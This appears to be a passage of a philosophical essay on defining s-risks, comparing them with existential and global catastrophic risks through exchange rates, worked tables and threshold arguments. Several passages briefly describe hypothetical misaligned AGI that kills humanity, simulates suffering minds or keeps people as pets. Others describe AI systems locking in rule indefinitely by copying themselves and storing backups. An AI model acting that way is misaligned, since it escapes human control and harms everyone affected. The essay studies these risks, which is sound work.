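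Population size also affected people's preferences. In an experiment with 789 people, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. Their preference for smaller unhappy populations grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that most people would care more about preventing vast misery than about creating vast happiness. That may be true, but no population in the experiment exceeded ten billion at any one time. Some participants also worried about overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them there would be none.

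Participants in another experiment gave clearly inconsistent answers. They preferred a world with 1,000 people in the worst possible misery and another 1,000 in slightly milder misery to a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the second group made the average misery milder. But when the researchers asked in general terms whether adding such people was good or bad, participants said it was bad.

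Surveys like these can show how common different views are, which matters to anyone who wants a definition most people can use or a policy most people would support. They can also show philosophers that their own intuitions are unusual. But they can't show that an exchange rate of three is correct, and the inconsistent answers suggest that many participants had no settled exchange rate.

### How good the future is to begin with

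An exchange rate between happiness and suffering sets the bar only when combined with a forecast, as it did for Althaus and Gloor's ticket buyers. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates the exchange rate, which is the ratio of good to bad that someone requires, from the forecast, which is the ratio of bad to good that they expect.

The better the future would otherwise be, the more suffering a disaster has to add before the net-negative definition applies. Each future in the table starts with one unit of suffering.

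| Happiness in the future | Extra suffering that brings the total to zero, at a rate of 1 | At a rate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Already negative |
| 1,000 | 999 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 9,999 |

Someone who expects a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering will recognise very few s-risks. A simple calculation supports Althaus and Gloor's view that this forecast is far too confident. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the future will contain as much suffering as a good future would contain happiness, and it will otherwise be perfect, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is only about 1,000 to one. An expected ratio of a million to one requires the chance of such a disaster to be about one in a million or less, which is hard to justify given that humans invented factory farming within the last century.

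Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make a more careful case for optimism in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*. They expect future people to have more knowledge, more time to reflect on their values, and better technology for acting on them. They also expect that powerful beings will mostly try to create things they regard as good, and that few will aim at suffering for its own sake. They conclude that humanity's survival is probably good, and that it may be good even by the standards of people who care mainly about suffering, because humanity's descendants could help beings elsewhere in the universe.

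DiGiovanni replies that good intentions do not guarantee good results. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Future people may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with chickens. Values may also become widespread because they are good at spreading rather than because they are good for sentient beings.

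DiGiovanni also points out a tension in the optimists' views. Many of them think a really good future requires a complicated mixture of things, such as freedom, knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Pain, however, can be very bad on its own. If so, a civilisation that only partly succeeds could miss most of the value and still produce a lot of suffering.

The disagreement can depend on a single estimate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz calculate whether humanity's descendants would relieve more suffering in space than they caused, and assume that these descendants will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence supports a ratio of at most ten, which reverses the result when the rest of the calculation is kept the same. Nobody has data that could settle which figure is closer to the truth.

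Pilz and colleagues set out to criticise Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but Pilz ends up cautiously agreeing with Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Pilz argues that the most extreme futures matter most, because an advanced AI that deliberately maximised value or disvalue would produce far more of it than any civilisation does by accident. An AI aiming at value seems much more likely than one aiming at disvalue. The argument is reasonable at an exchange rate of one, where suffering counts as much as equally intense happiness. At a rate of 100, if the two extremes are equally intense, the good one would have to be more than 100 times as likely as the bad one to outweigh it.

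It is also hard to tell whether suffering outweighs happiness today. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola's team found to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the total for humanity turns negative. That result depends heavily on where along the scale a life stops being good. Animals add more uncertainty. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any one time. A cod can produce a million young, nearly all of which die early. If most of these short lives are slightly bad, the fifth premise of Mogensen's argument implies that the world could very easily be bad on balance already. Without that premise, an optimist can still hold that the best human lives outweigh these short ones.

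Crisp's *Pessimism about the Future* asks whether it would be bad if an asteroid instantly destroyed all sentient life on Earth and prevented it from evolving again. Parfit thought the future might be very good, since people could have billions of years to abolish suffering. Crisp answers that many people will endure extreme agony in the meantime. If nothing can make up for an hour of torture, the asteroid would be good overall even if everyone born after the next century had a perfect life. Crisp claims only that this pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism. For someone who accepted it, a forecast of more happiness would make no difference, because no amount of later happiness could bring the future's value above zero.

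## S-risks, existential risks and catastrophic suffering risks compared

The asteroid that Crisp imagines would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even if a pessimist ought to welcome it. It would not be a suffering catastrophe, because it would instantly end all sentient life on Earth. So some existential risks are not s-risks. It is harder to say whether every s-risk is an existential risk, and writers on the subject disagree.

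### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

In a 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel said that s-risks are existential risks and placed them beyond extinction on both axes of Bostrom's grid, scope and severity.

The LessWrong entry reaches the same answer from Bostrom's 2002 wording. A future of intense suffering on an astronomical scale would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so the risk of such a future is existential. The entry then sorts existential risks by whether humans die out and whether immense suffering follows. Its examples all involve a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human values. The AGI might kill everyone without causing immense suffering, or kill everyone and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations. It might instead let humans survive but fill the universe with severe suffering, or keep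 people as pets, which would limit their growth but not torment them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) also call s-risks "a special class of existential risks".

Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* lists two common mistakes: discussing s-risks as if they had nothing to do with existential risks, and treating them as a subset of existential risks. The categories overlap a great deal. For example, a stable totalitarian regime could both destroy humanity's prospects and keep billions of people in slavery-like conditions in every generation. But an event could also cause astronomical suffering while leaving most of humanity's potential intact, which would make it a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one.

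The Center accepted this possibility in June 2019, when it added to Daniel's text the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone might regard such a universe as fulfilling humanity's potential, though the Center observes that this seems to require the view that the happiness and other good things outweigh the suffering. On all plausible moral views, preventing the suffering would still be valuable, but the views might differ on how much it matters compared with securing a flourishing future.

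### What it means to lose potential

The potential lost in the mixed universe depends on how much happiness it takes to offset a given amount of suffering. Suppose a universe full of happiness is worth 100, and each quarter of the universe can hold as much suffering as happiness.

| Happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering | Value of the mixed universe | Loss compared with a fully happy one |
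|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | −50 | 150% |

At a rate of three or more, almost anyone would call the loss drastic. At a rate of one, whether it is drastic is a judgement call, since a loss of 50 per cent is at the very edge of what Greaves would count as an existential catastrophe. The table also shows that a universe filled with suffering is worse than an empty one, but that the mixed universe is worse than an empty one only at rates above three. LessWrong's entry therefore goes too far when it suggests that all s-risks are arguably worse than death.

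These percentages assume that a fully happy universe was possible. If the three happy quarters could exist only because of whatever causes the suffering in the fourth, the mixed universe might be the best achievable. Reaching it would waste nothing at a rate of one, but at a rate of five it would be a terrible failure, because the best achievable future would be an empty universe.

The word "potential" is also ambiguous. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible, an idea that the philosopher Toby Ord mentions in *The Precipice* (2020). Greaves objects with the case of a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so on this reading the dictators have destroyed no potential, even though humanity's prospects are dreadful. If a good future is worth 100 and the dictatorship −20, the expected value is −18.8. Similarly,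 a galaxy of tormented minds with a 1 per cent chance of rescue would not be an existential catastrophe on this reading, although it would be a suffering catastrophe on any of the three definitions if the numbers were large enough.

On another reading, potential is the value people should expect if humanity behaves as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejects this too, since many existential catastrophes are catastrophic precisely because nobody expects humanity to behave well. For example, a civilisation might run factory farms on millions of planets for a billion years simply because its citizens didn't care. They could close the farms at any time, so on this reading their potential would remain intact throughout.

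Greaves concludes that "potential" makes most sense as expected value, which depends on how likely people are to close the farms as well as on whether they could. This reading has the odd consequence that one event can be both an existential eucatastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the name "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite of an existential catastrophe, and Greaves defines it as an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to, or greater than, its whole existing expected value. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and that, because extinction is likely, the expected value of the future is only 20. An event that made the mixed universe certain would raise that to 50, at an exchange rate of one. The rise of 30 is larger than the original 20, so the event would be an existential eucatastrophe. It would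 also be a suffering catastrophe on the Earth-history definition, because a quarter of the universe would be full of suffering.

One of Aird's diagrams shows "people decide to lock in vast nonhuman suffering" as an existential catastrophe. When a reader asked why, Aird answered that humanity's potential is its ability to bring about something close to the best possible future. Even the best future might conceivably contain vast suffering, but Aird thought it quite likely that a future with astronomical amounts of it would fall well short of the best possible. Aird acknowledges in the post that this is a judgement about values. On an ethical theory that gives suffering enough weight, anything short of almost eradicating it might be an existential catastrophe, and Daniel would then be right that existential risks include all s-risks. By contrast, a classical utilitarian who expects some misery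 in any large and happy civilisation would think that many s-risks are not existential risks.

### Suffering that ends

Existential catastrophes are usually taken to be permanent, but suffering need not be. In a case Greaves calls "short-lived astronomical suffering", a sadist tortures an astronomical number of people this century but leaves the world after 2200 as it would otherwise have been. Suppose that painless extinction today is worth 0, the good future after 2200 is worth 100, and the torture is worth −150. The sadist then reduces the value of the future from 100 to −50, a loss of 150 per cent. This is worse than extinction, so without a permanence condition the torture is an existential catastrophe.

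Greaves explains in a footnote that whether the condition excludes this case depends on how people measure the loss. If they keep valuing the whole future from the 2020s onward, the loss never goes away, because in the year 3000 it will still be true that the sadist made that future 150 units worse. The condition then doesn't exclude the case. If they value only what is still to come at each date, the condition does exclude it, because the loss has disappeared by 2200, when the remaining future is worth 100, as it would have been without the sadist.

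Greaves excludes it for a practical reason, to keep attention on realistic dangers, although this sacrifices some simplicity and breadth. The reason does not depend on how bad the torture is. When a loss consists of missing happiness, its permanence is a good guide to its size, because most of a golden age that starts a century late is still to come. But recovery does not help people who have already endured torture.

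Short bursts of enormous suffering are also less far-fetched for minds that run on computers. In the story that opens Daniel's talk, an uploaded mind experiences months of solitary confinement in a few seconds of ordinary time. At such speeds, a century could contain far more than a century of misery for each mind. As a toy example of a measure that would help against suffering but hardly at all against extinction, Daniel describes a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. It could kill everyone before then, but the shutdown would prevent suffering from lasting for billions of years. Even so, 1,000 years might be long enough for an astronomical amount of suffering.

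It can be hard to tell at the time whether a disaster is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes, and describes each by whether humans survive, what their civilisation can still do and how much meaningful control they have. Such a description can't establish that a loss is irreversible, because similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. A reader of Aird's post asked for a related distinction, between a collapse from which humanity cannot recover and one from which it merely never does. The sadist's victims could not know whether their loss was permanent until they knew whether the torture would end. But anyone who could count the victims would already know that there had been more suffering than in all of Earth's past.

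Daniel's claim is therefore most nearly true under the net-negative definition. If an event permanently turns a future that people expected to be good into one that is worse than nothing, it removes more than 100 per cent of the expected value and is an existential catastrophe. The claim fails for brief disasters like the sadist's and for futures that people already expected to be bad. Under the other two definitions, which leave happiness out of the comparison, many s-risks could occur in a civilisation that fulfils most of its potential, so Aird's overlapping circles fit those definitions better.

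### Global catastrophes

Global catastrophic risks are a well-established category of risks less severe than existential risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Aird quotes, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković describe a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They say that 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, as in a major earthquake, would be too little. An influenza pandemic that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would be enough, even if some region of the world escaped entirely. They leave the definition vague between these figures and see no need for a precise cut-off "at this stage".

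Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Ćirković's book in *Risk Analysis*, treats roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses as the threshold for a global catastrophe, although they offered those figures as a clear case. A disaster that killed a million people would fall below Baum's threshold but might still be a global catastrophe under their definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm.

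Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover. That is now about 800 million people, or 80 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković thought were clearly enough, though people can be affected without dying. One of Grey and Segerie's examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which they say killed 50 million to 100 million people. This was well under 10 per cent of the people then alive, so the pandemic meets their standard only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered.

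*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, but Aird points out that some existential catastrophes might cause no sudden deaths or economic damage. Ord describes "desired dystopias", which most people at the time would favour. For example, people might lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines can't feel anything. These would be existential catastrophes, but not global catastrophes under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. Aird also cites Yassif's broader definition, which includes anything that could permanently undermine civilisation's long-term potential, whether or not anyone notices the harm.

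A suffering catastrophe could go unnoticed in the same way. Its victims might be animals, digital minds, or people who suffer for generations without a sudden rise in deaths. People might even welcome its cause. Aird's example is a desired dystopia in which humanity makes other planets habitable and fills them with suffering wild animals because nobody sees this as a problem.

The usual measures of catastrophe are a poor guide to suffering, even when the victims are human. Bostrom observed in 2002 that the worst disasters in history, including both world wars and the great plagues, had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. Factory farming has no comparable human death toll, but DiGiovanni thinks it plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history.

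### A name for what falls below the bar

The forum researcher called serious risks that fall short of s-risks "catastrophic suffering risks". The label follows an older pair of terms, so an s-risk is to a catastrophic suffering risk as an existential risk is to a global catastrophic risk. The researcher explained that "s-risk" felt more severe because it brought "x-risk" to mind, while "catastrophic suffering risk" brought "catastrophic risk" to mind.

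Leighton found this odd, and the researcher agreed. "Catastrophic" sounds milder than "existential", which already refers to an extreme. But "suffering" doesn't refer to any particular amount, so adding "catastrophic" to "suffering risk" seems to pick out the worst suffering risks, just as "fatal accident" picks out the worst accidents. People who have learned "s-risk" as a technical term may not notice the problem, but newcomers will run into it as soon as they see the words written out in full.

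The parallel is also loose because existential catastrophes differ from lesser ones in whether humanity can recover, whereas the researcher's test for an s-risk is whether the suffering outweighs everything good. The researcher also didn't say how much suffering is enough to be catastrophic. One could borrow Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, so that 10,000 lives of severe suffering would be too few and 10 million would be enough. Factory farming would then easily qualify. Even if each of the roughly 70 billion land animals killed in a year suffered only a thousandth as much as a person with a miserable life, the total would be equivalent to 70 million such people.

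The researcher also mentioned "astronomical waste" as a possible term, but preferred to keep it for good things that people fail to bring about. Bostrom used it this way in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the paper concludes that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up well-being and are neutral about risk. A galaxy that stays empty for ever, when it could have held trillions of happy people, is an astronomical waste in which nobody suffers. Someone who thinks creating happy people is neutral would see nothing wrong with the empty galaxy, but would object strongly to alien farms. The word "astronomical" also makes the term unsuitable for the smaller amounts of suffering Leighton had in mind.

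Leighton asked the question in August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* page, and the researcher's label does not seem to have spread since. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, from late 2025, clearly could have used it. The article warns that a dystopia is an s-risk only if the suffering is astronomical in scale, for example if it spreads to other planets, but it has no name for the dystopias that fall short. The closest alternative may be the title phrase of *Concerns about Suffering on a Gigantic Scale*, but it covers s-risks and global catastrophic risks together, so it doesn't distinguish a lesser suffering risk from an s-risk.

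### How recent writers define s-risks

*Facing Up to the Worst* keeps the Earth-history definition almost word for word. Grey and Segerie begin with a similar definition but compare future suffering with "all suffering in human history". If that means only human suffering, it removes the difficulty about insects and makes the threshold far lower. Two sentences later, they describe s-risks as futures with orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. That is a different standard, since about 15 times as many people have ever lived as are alive now.

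Their examples range even more widely. Some involve trillions of digital minds working in terrible conditions. In another, future scientists run detailed simulations of evolution and accidentally create "millions of suffering beings". People now kill more land animals than that for meat every hour or two, so this would be a lesser suffering catastrophe, not an s-risk, unless scientists ran such simulations in enormous numbers. Calling it an s-risk is an easy mistake when a field has a well-known term only for the largest cases.

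80,000 Hours introduces s-risks by the Earth-history standard, then says that people who use the term often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. Its example of such an outcome is a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship. It adds that s-risk researchers are often concerned with still worse outcomes, such as the same dictatorship after it has learned to settle space.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, which lists work up to 2026, states the group's goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI. Under that goal, researchers can work on the worst cases without deciding how bad an outcome must be to count as an s-risk.

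### Six cases under each definition

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see when we apply them all to the same cases. The cases below use some invented figures. We assume that 10^32 victims of severe suffering are expected from all other sources, and that the expected-share definition compares this number with the size of the event if it happens. We also assume that every miserable life is as bad as every happy life is good.

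The dictatorship keeps 10 billion people at a time in misery for a billion years, or 10^17 lives of a century each. The alien farms hold 10^30 animals in a galaxy with 10^33 happy people. In the wildlife case, 10^33 happy people have irreversibly spread animals to 100 billion planets. Each planet will have as many wild vertebrates as Earth has had so far. That makes 5 × 10^32 animals across all the planets, and their lives are bad on balance. The utopia has 10^35 people who each get one mild headache. The sadist tortures 2 × 10^33 people before 2200, and 10^33 happy people live afterwards.

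| Case | Earth-history definition | Expected-share definition | Net-negative definition | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming today | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lasting world dictatorship on Earth | Only if wild animals don't count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if misery counts as well as deaths |
| Alien factory farms in a happy galaxy | Yes | No | Only at exchange rates above 1,000 | Only at very high exchange rates | No |
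| Wildlife on many planets | Only if wild animals count | Yes | Only at exchange rates above 2 | Depends on the exchange rate | No |
| Headache utopia | No | No | No | No | No |
| Short-lived spike of torture | Yes | Yes | Yes, judged from today | Only if the loss need not be permanent | Yes |

Writers who use the same definition disagree about the dictatorship. Aird gives a stable global totalitarian regime as an example of a suffering catastrophe, whereas the Center for Reducing Suffering says that a dystopia has to reach an astronomical scale first. They may have different amounts of past suffering in mind. A regime with 10 billion miserable subjects at a time would need about 1,200 years to have as many victims as there have been humans. It would need 50 trillion years to match the number of wild vertebrates that have lived so far, and Earth will probably be habitable for only another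 billion or so. Someone who counts wild animals equally with humans would therefore have to say that no dictatorship confined to Earth could be an s-risk.

The expected-share definition also excludes the dictatorship, but because 10^17 victims are negligible compared with 10^32. Someone sure that humanity would never leave Earth would expect far less suffering in total, and so might count the dictatorship as an s-risk under this definition. If 10^17 miserable lives are enough to count as astronomical, the net-negative definition includes the dictatorship, because almost no happiness would offset the misery.

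Counting animals has the opposite effect on the wildlife case. If wild animals can't suffer, the planets contain no suffering, but if they can, and they account for most of the suffering in Earth's past, then 100 billion planets like Earth will contain about 100 billion times as much. How much a fish counts compared with a person makes no difference here, because the comparison is between wild animals on those planets and wild animals on Earth. So someone who believes that wild animals suffer a great deal will class the wildlife as an s-risk and the dictatorship as something less, and someone who doubts it will do the opposite. On the expected-share definition, an animal's weight does matter. The animals' suffering is five times the expected total if each animal counts as much as a tormented mind, but only 0.5 per cent of it if each counts for a thousandth as much.

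In the wildlife example, the future starts to count as an existential catastrophe and as net-negative at nearly the same exchange rates. At a rate of one, the animals' suffering cancels half the value of the 10^33 happy lives, which is a borderline existential catastrophe. At 1.8, it cancels 90 per cent. Above two, the future is worse than nothing, so it also meets the net-negative definition.

At ordinary exchange rates, Leighton's alien farms are an s-risk only on the Earth-history definition. They have about 250 times as many victims as there have been lives on Earth, even counting insects. But those 10^30 victims are only 1 per cent of the expected total, and happy people outnumber them by a thousand to one. At an exchange rate of one, the farms reduce the value of the galaxy by 0.1 per cent, or 0.2 per cent if the aliens could have been happy instead, which is too little to count as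 a drastic loss of potential.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who care about the long-run future should also attend to losses of this size. It proposes the term "grand challenges" for events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of life from Earth by at least one part in a thousand. If people already expected a future like this galaxy, a decision about whether to allow the farms would barely qualify. Althaus and Gloor's future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones would not, because the unhappy beings reduce its value by only about one part in ten billion. "Grand challenge" covers lost happiness as well as suffering, so it can't replace "catastrophic suffering risk", but it can include the farms, which the scheme would otherwise leave out because it covers only drastic losses.

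The headache utopia, which was a major reason the Center changed its definition, fails all three. The headaches aren't severe, and they don't come close to outweighing the happiness. Together they are equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 years of torture. The 10^32 expected victims would suffer 50,000 times as much even if each suffered for only a year.

Factory farming has the same row of answers as the headache utopia. It is too small for any definition of an s-risk, people could still end it, and most of its victims are not human. Yet it subjects tens of billions of animals a year to lives that many people think are worse than never being born, while the utopia is a future that almost anyone would choose. A name for disasters like factory farming would be useful, even one as awkward as "catastrophic suffering risk".

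## Whether there is a sharp line

The forum researcher who proposed the name "catastrophic suffering risk" for risks below the s-risk threshold denied that anything changes at the threshold. In the researcher's view, a suffering risk just under the threshold deserves the same treatment as one just over it, whereas existential risks differ sharply from lesser catastrophes because humanity can never recover from them.

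### The last one per cent

The best-known argument for separating extinction from other catastrophes comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit writes that most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

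The reason is the length of the future. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of its possible history is still to come. With today's population of 8 billion, a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more people than a war that kills 99%. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth, the war that kills everyone also prevents about 125 million future lives for each of those extra deaths.

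Parfit expected two different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie in the future. The argument therefore doesn't depend on one particular theory of value, though it holds only if the future would be worth having.

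Each additional victim of a suffering catastrophe adds one victim's suffering, whether there are already a million others or 10^30. The number of victims therefore has no threshold like that of extinction, where one more death can end a species.

Suppose the threshold for an s-risk is 10^30 victims, and two possible disasters would reach 99 per cent and 101 per cent of it. They differ by 2 × 10^28 victims, about five times the number of lives in Earth's past, including insects. That is a good reason to prefer preventing the larger disaster if all else is equal, but it is only about 2 per cent of either total. If the larger disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the smaller has a 10.3 per cent chance, the smaller is worse in expectation. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a few per cent, so it makes more sense to ask which disaster is easier to prevent than which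 one meets the threshold.

A disaster with 99 per cent of the suffering needed to count as an s-risk deserves nearly the same treatment as one with 101 per cent, but not exactly the same, and small differences add up. After 114 steps of 2 per cent each, the suffering has fallen to a tenth of what it was. A long enough chain of such steps could lead down to a single headache, but it wouldn't follow that the headache deserves the same treatment as an s-risk.

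The continuity argument would fail if something important changed right at the threshold for an s-risk. Three changes are plausible candidates: the future stops being worth having, suffering becomes irreversible, or suffering becomes unbearable.

### When the future stops being worth having

If painless extinction is worth zero, the net-negative bar marks a real change, because futures with a value above zero are better than extinction and those below it are worse.

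However, very little is at stake near the point of reversal. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If a disaster would leave the future worth 1, painless extinction afterwards would lose one unit. If the disaster were slightly worse and left the future worth −1, extinction would save one unit. Someone who confused the two and chose wrongly would lose one unit, a hundredth of the value of a good future.

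The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* describes a similar step for single experiences. A bad state of mind differs in kind from a perfectly neutral one, even if it is only very slightly bad. Likewise, a future just below zero is in a different category from one just above it but is hardly any worse.

Parfit's comparison also loses its force at the net-negative definition's threshold, where humanity's long-run future is worth about zero. If the future were worth that little, the war that kills everyone would be worse than the war that leaves survivors only because of the 80 million extra deaths. Most people would then be right that the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors is bigger than the difference between the two wars.

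A future with an expected value of zero can still involve enormous stakes if nobody knows how it will turn out. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0. Survival and extinction then have the same expected value, but someone able to choose between them would gain 50 units on average by first finding out which future lies ahead. Raising the chance of the good future by ten percentage points would be worth 20. The stakes are large because the two possible futures are far apart in value, and they would be almost as large if the average were 1 or −1.

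### When suffering becomes irreversible

Lock-in is the closest counterpart to extinction because it also rules out recovery. DiGiovanni uses "persistent states" for conditions that, once reached, last for a very long time or forever. These states matter partly because the effects of present actions are so hard to predict over millions of years. If the world is heading for one of two persistent states, and one is much more prone to s-risks, people only have to predict what will push the world towards the safer one in the near future.

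Irreversibility can greatly increase the total suffering. A regime might keep 100 people at a time in torment, each for a century. If it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it lasts 100 years on average and has about 100 victims. At 0.01 per cent, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has about 10,000 victims. If it never falls and Earth stays habitable for a billion years, it has a billion victims.

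But even a billion victims is fewer than one for every hundred humans ever born, so this permanent regime is well below the Earth-history bar. The sadist in Greaves's example, who tortures an astronomical number of people before 2200, is far above the bar but makes nothing permanent. Irreversibility marks a sharp change in how long suffering lasts, but it can occur at almost any total amount of suffering.

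Even duration may not provide a sharp line. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in to include entering the "basin of attraction" of a lasting state, meaning the conditions from which civilisation will drift into it. In one of its examples, a dictator secures power for only ten years, uses them to find a way to rule for another 20, and in that time gains the advanced AI needed to rule indefinitely. The regime does not become permanent on any single day. DiGiovanni similarly warns that gradual convergence on a bad persistent state may be hard to prevent.

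*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution for ever by copying themselves, storing backups and checking new versions against old ones. Groups might also settle different star systems and be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, which would preserve the original division of space. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, a reader doubted that AI rulers with fixed values would rule unchanged for ever. New evidence could change what their concepts mean to them, and rational agents sometimes act at random, so their rule could end by chance. If that is right, even the strongest lock-in would make escape very unlikely rather than impossible.

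Irreversibility still matters a great deal for deciding when to act. People can postpone work on suffering that their descendants will be able to stop, but not on suffering that is about to become permanent. This is a good reason to assess how reversible any suffering risk is, which is a separate question from whether it is an s-risk.

### When suffering becomes unbearable

Lexical views hold that no amount of mild suffering is as bad as suffering that is extreme enough. They draw a sharp line based on how intense suffering is, whereas every definition of an s-risk requires a very large total. Their line is therefore different from the one the continuity argument denies, though it resembles it.

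Critics of lexical views doubt that there is a sharp line even in intensity. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, sets out the usual objection, which starts with a person burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. Burning at 490 degrees for ten days seems worse, and 480 degrees for 100 days worse still. After 45 such steps, the person spends 10^45 days at 50 degrees. If each step does make things worse, then enough mild discomfort is worse than a day of burning, and the lexical view is false.

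Vinding replies that the temperatures are misleading because what matters is how the person feels. An object at 200 degrees that touches the skin for a split second may cause no suffering, while an iron rod at 100 degrees is dreadful if it stays against the skin. A very long time at 50 degrees would become much worse than "uncomfortably hot". Vinding describes a view on which suffering crosses the line when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. This inability depends on the person and on how long the pain has lasted, and it can come in degrees. A defender of the view therefore doesn't have to name a temperature, or even an exact level of distress, at which suffering crosses the line.

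This reply makes lexical views more plausible, but it does not give s-risks a sharp line. One person in unbearable agony for an hour passes the intensity threshold, but this is nowhere near an s-risk by any definition. Chronic but bearable misery across 10^30 lives would add up to astronomical suffering without reaching that threshold.

Counting only unbearable suffering doesn't create a sharp line at the threshold either. If an s-risk requires 10^30 unbearable lives, disasters with 99 per cent and 101 per cent of that number fall on opposite sides of the threshold but differ in size by only about 2 per cent. On a lexical view, the great change comes between no unbearable lives and one, and almost every future with people in it will have at least one.

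One of Mogensen's premises, that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, comes closer to implying a break in the total. If the number needed were exactly ten billion, enough slightly bad lives could be as bad as 9.9 billion tortured ones, but no number could be as bad as 10.1 billion. However, Mogensen's separability premise lowers this threshold to a single tortured life. Anyone who wanted to keep it at ten billion would have to reject separability and justify choosing ten billion rather than eleven.

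### How sharp the existential line is

The forum researcher's contrast depends on existential risks having a sharp line. Extinction comes close to having one, since it happens when the last person dies. But existential catastrophes also include disasters that people survive, and for these the line is much less clear.

Greaves welcomes the vagueness of saying that an existential catastrophe must destroy a "large fraction" of expected value, which could mean 50 or 90 per cent. Whichever figure people choose, losses just below it will be almost as bad as losses just above it. If the figure is 50 per cent, for example, an event that destroys 49 per cent of the future's value is almost as bad as one that destroys 51 per cent. Similarly, a suffering risk at 99 per cent of the threshold for an s-risk is almost as bad as one at 101 per cent.

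Greaves points out that recovery is hardly ever strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. A useful definition therefore has to depend on how likely recovery is, rather than whether it is possible, and likelihood comes in degrees.

Greaves describes a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling, and thinks this "narrow escape hatch" should not stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe. Cases with a higher chance of the regime falling are harder to classify. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and will be worth −20 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls.

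| Chance that the regime falls | Expected value of the future | Loss caused by the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −18.8 | 118.8% |
| 25% | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 40 | 60% |
| 58% | about 50 | about 50% |
| 90% | 88 | 12% |

No row of the table is a natural cutoff. If an existential catastrophe requires a loss of more than 90 per cent, the takeover qualifies when the chance of escape is below 25 per cent. If it requires a loss of more than 50 per cent, the takeover qualifies when the chance is below about 58 per cent.

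If people did overthrow the regime against the odds, Greaves suggests describing the events as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. On this description, the takeover was still worth almost any sacrifice to prevent, given the evidence available at the time. It also means that, on this definition, humanity can sometimes recover from an existential catastrophe.

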